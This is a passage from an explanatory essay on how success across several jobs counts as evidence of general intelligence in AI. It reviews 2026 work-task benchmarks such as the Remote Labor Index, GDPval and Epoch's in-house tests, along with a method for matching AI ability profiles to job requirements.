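A failure changes the odds more than a success here. The generally intelligent AI fails 20% of the time and the narrow one 60%, so each failure divides the odds of general intelligence by three. An AI that succeeded in four jobs and failed in one would have odds of about 5.3 to 9, or a probability of 37%, less than half that of an AI that succeeded in all five.

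Success in related jobs is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. If the five jobs were bookkeeper, payroll clerk, credit controller, accounts assistant and auditor's junior, a narrow AI that could do the bookkeeping could probably do the rest. Suppose that after succeeding in the first job, the generally intelligent AI has a 95% chance of succeeding in each of the others and the narrow one has a 90% chance. The first success still doubles the odds that the AI is generally intelligent, but the other four together multiply them by only about 1.24, and the observer ends up 22% confident instead of 78%.

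Training on the jobs beforehand has a similar effect. If the makers had trained the narrow AI on all five jobs, raising its chance of success in each from 0.4 to 0.75, five successes would raise the observer's confidence only from 10% to 13%. Language models learn from text that covers most occupations, so an examiner would struggle to find an ordinary office job that was completely new to them. A newly invented job would be a better test.

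The choice between "general" and "narrow" is a simplification. Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, and people may care more about how many jobs an AI can do. As with repeated work samples, five successes don't establish that number, because an AI that succeeded in five jobs drawn at random from a long list might still be able to do only slightly more than half of the jobs on it.

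### How broad current AI systems are

The best evidence about the breadth of AIs' abilities comes from large collections of tasks that take hours or days, not from AIs holding several jobs for months. Results vary greatly with the kind of work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis, and the typical one had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Common faults included corrupted files and unfinished work, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted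 eight minutes.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which covered only the 218 projects that evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model. Part of the rise came from changes to the testing, which gave the agents more time, better software and a second agent to criticise their work. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the July score probably understates what the best models can do now.

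The time a project would take a person did not predict whether an AI could do it. Models failed at some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. They could also seem more capable than they were. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An AI judge that the Center tested overrated the newest models by two to three times, partly because it had trouble opening and inspecting such files.

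GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gives a very different impression. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include preparing a quote for a medical equipment buyer and answering an enquiry about a pension plan. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts also compare the AI's work with a human's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the human on 74% of tasks. Brand and Burnham also review APEX-Agents, which places tasks from banking, consulting and law among many irrelevant files.

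| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a human | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) |

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its xhigh setting but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge how much paid work the model could do. Evaluators must be able to inspect Remote Labor Index results on a web page, so the test favours visual projects, which AI systems have been weaker at. GDPval is easier than most office work in one respect, because each task comes with clear instructions and any files it needs. Neither test requires the AI to ask a client what they meant or work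 in a team, so even a perfect score would not show that it could handle much of the bookkeeper's correspondence.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Burnham works, tried to get closer to real employment by testing AI on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer versions didn't meet the standard expected of an employee either. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but the testers judged the AIs by the standards they apply to people.

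Leading models perform unevenly even across technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but 164 on its index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. On these scores, a manager who chose Astra to write software because it was the best at mathematics would have picked the weaker of the two models for that job.

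This unevenness doesn't prove that the systems are as narrow as Deep Blue, which would score zero on every test in the table. People are uneven too, and a good researcher may be hopeless at graphic design. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, that AI has been improving across a broad range of work at once, rather than in sudden jumps at a few tasks. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. The cause may be a growing general ability, or it may be that developers keep adding training data about everything. Because either would produce the same pattern, success at several text-based jobs is weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same number of independent successes would be.

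The result is different on a test closer to Chollet's definition. Along with the definition, he proposed puzzles that need almost no learned knowledge, so a system has to work out each one afresh. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to those puzzles. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was capable only of local generalisation. That view now looks out of date. But the same model fell short of an employee's standard at Epoch, so the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles evidently isn't enough to do a job well.

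### Matching abilities to tasks

In their August 2026 report, Prunty and colleagues suggest a way to predict which jobs an AI could do without trying it in each one. They compare it to high jumping. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict how the athlete will do at any height. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts is little help unless the coach also knows how high the bar was.

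Their method has three stages:

1. Measure the AI. The researchers listed 18 abilities, including working memory, planning and understanding what other people think. Two language models rated how much of each ability about 20,000 test questions demanded, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the others into eight groups. A statistical model then estimated an AI's level in each group from the questions it got right and wrong.
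2. Measure the work. Employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity they imagined building a robot helper, chose the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them.
3. Combine the two, by averaging the AI's levels with the employees' points as weights.

In an invented example, bookkeeping needs 40% memory, 30% language and 30% planning. One AI has levels of 6, 4 and 2 in these, and another has 4 in all three. Their scores are:

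(0.4 × 6) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.2

(0.4 × 4) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.3 × 4) = 4.0

The AI that plans poorly scores slightly higher because its excellent memory makes up for its poor planning. This ranking is wrong if nobody can do bookkeeping without planning. The method has a setting that gives more weight to the weakest ability, and at its extreme the scores would be 2 and 4. The user has to decide which setting suits the work.

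The researchers profiled six models, mostly small or older ones. All six were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaker in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 work activities, but this is weak evidence of general ability because it follows largely from the survey. Employees gave similar weights to the same abilities for almost every activity, so a model that led on those abilities was likely to lead everywhere.

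Employers can't yet use the scores to predict whether an AI will succeed. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the task required, so the scores only show which of several AIs suits a task better. The questions were also mainly text, and the models answered them without the tools and software a working agent would have. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the method to choose what to try in a pilot.

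If researchers can fix these problems, ability profiles would make success in one job more useful as evidence. An AI that kept the books for six months would have shown at least the level of memory and planning that bookkeeping requires. An examiner could then predict that it would manage other jobs with similar requirements, and test that prediction. The profile would not support the same prediction about a job that required much more spatial reasoning or empathy.

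### Jobs that change as AI improves

Some people object that no list of jobs can measure general intelligence, because jobs change once AI can do part of them. Brand and Burnham expect AIs that score highly on tests like GDPval to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking results. The newsletter Import AI (2026) contrasts growth in what AI can do with growth in the areas where people keep an advantage.

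If a job changes, an AI's score on it can fall even though the AI's ability hasn't. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of ten equal tasks and an AI can do six of them. The firm gives the AI those six, and the bookkeeper takes on six new ones, such as checking the AI's entries and advising the owner on prices. If the AI can't do any of the new tasks, the share of the bookkeeper's job it can do falls from 60% to 0%.

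A fixed list avoids this problem. The Remote Labor Index uses the same projects each time, so a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% can't result from a change in what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues also propose measuring how much cheaper the whole set becomes when a client can use an AI for any project it does acceptably. But the longer a list stays fixed, the more time AI developers have to prepare for it. To slow that preparation, Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

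Mazeika and colleagues also argue that changes in the job market matter less for AI than they did for earlier machines. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could retrain for new work that the calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting", meaning without just being fitted to those particular tasks, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but whether the AI has overfitted is much of what an examiner would want to find out. An AI could score highly on today's jobs because its makers had prepared it for each of them, and then need the same preparation for every new one.

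New jobs are therefore useful to an examiner, since nobody can have trained an AI on work that didn't exist when it was trained. The bookkeeping firm could run a small version of this test by starting to rent out its equipment in the fourth month and asking the AI to work out how to track deposits, damage and late returns. If the AI learned this from one conversation with the owner, without being retrained, that would be better evidence of general intelligence than another three months of reconciling invoices.
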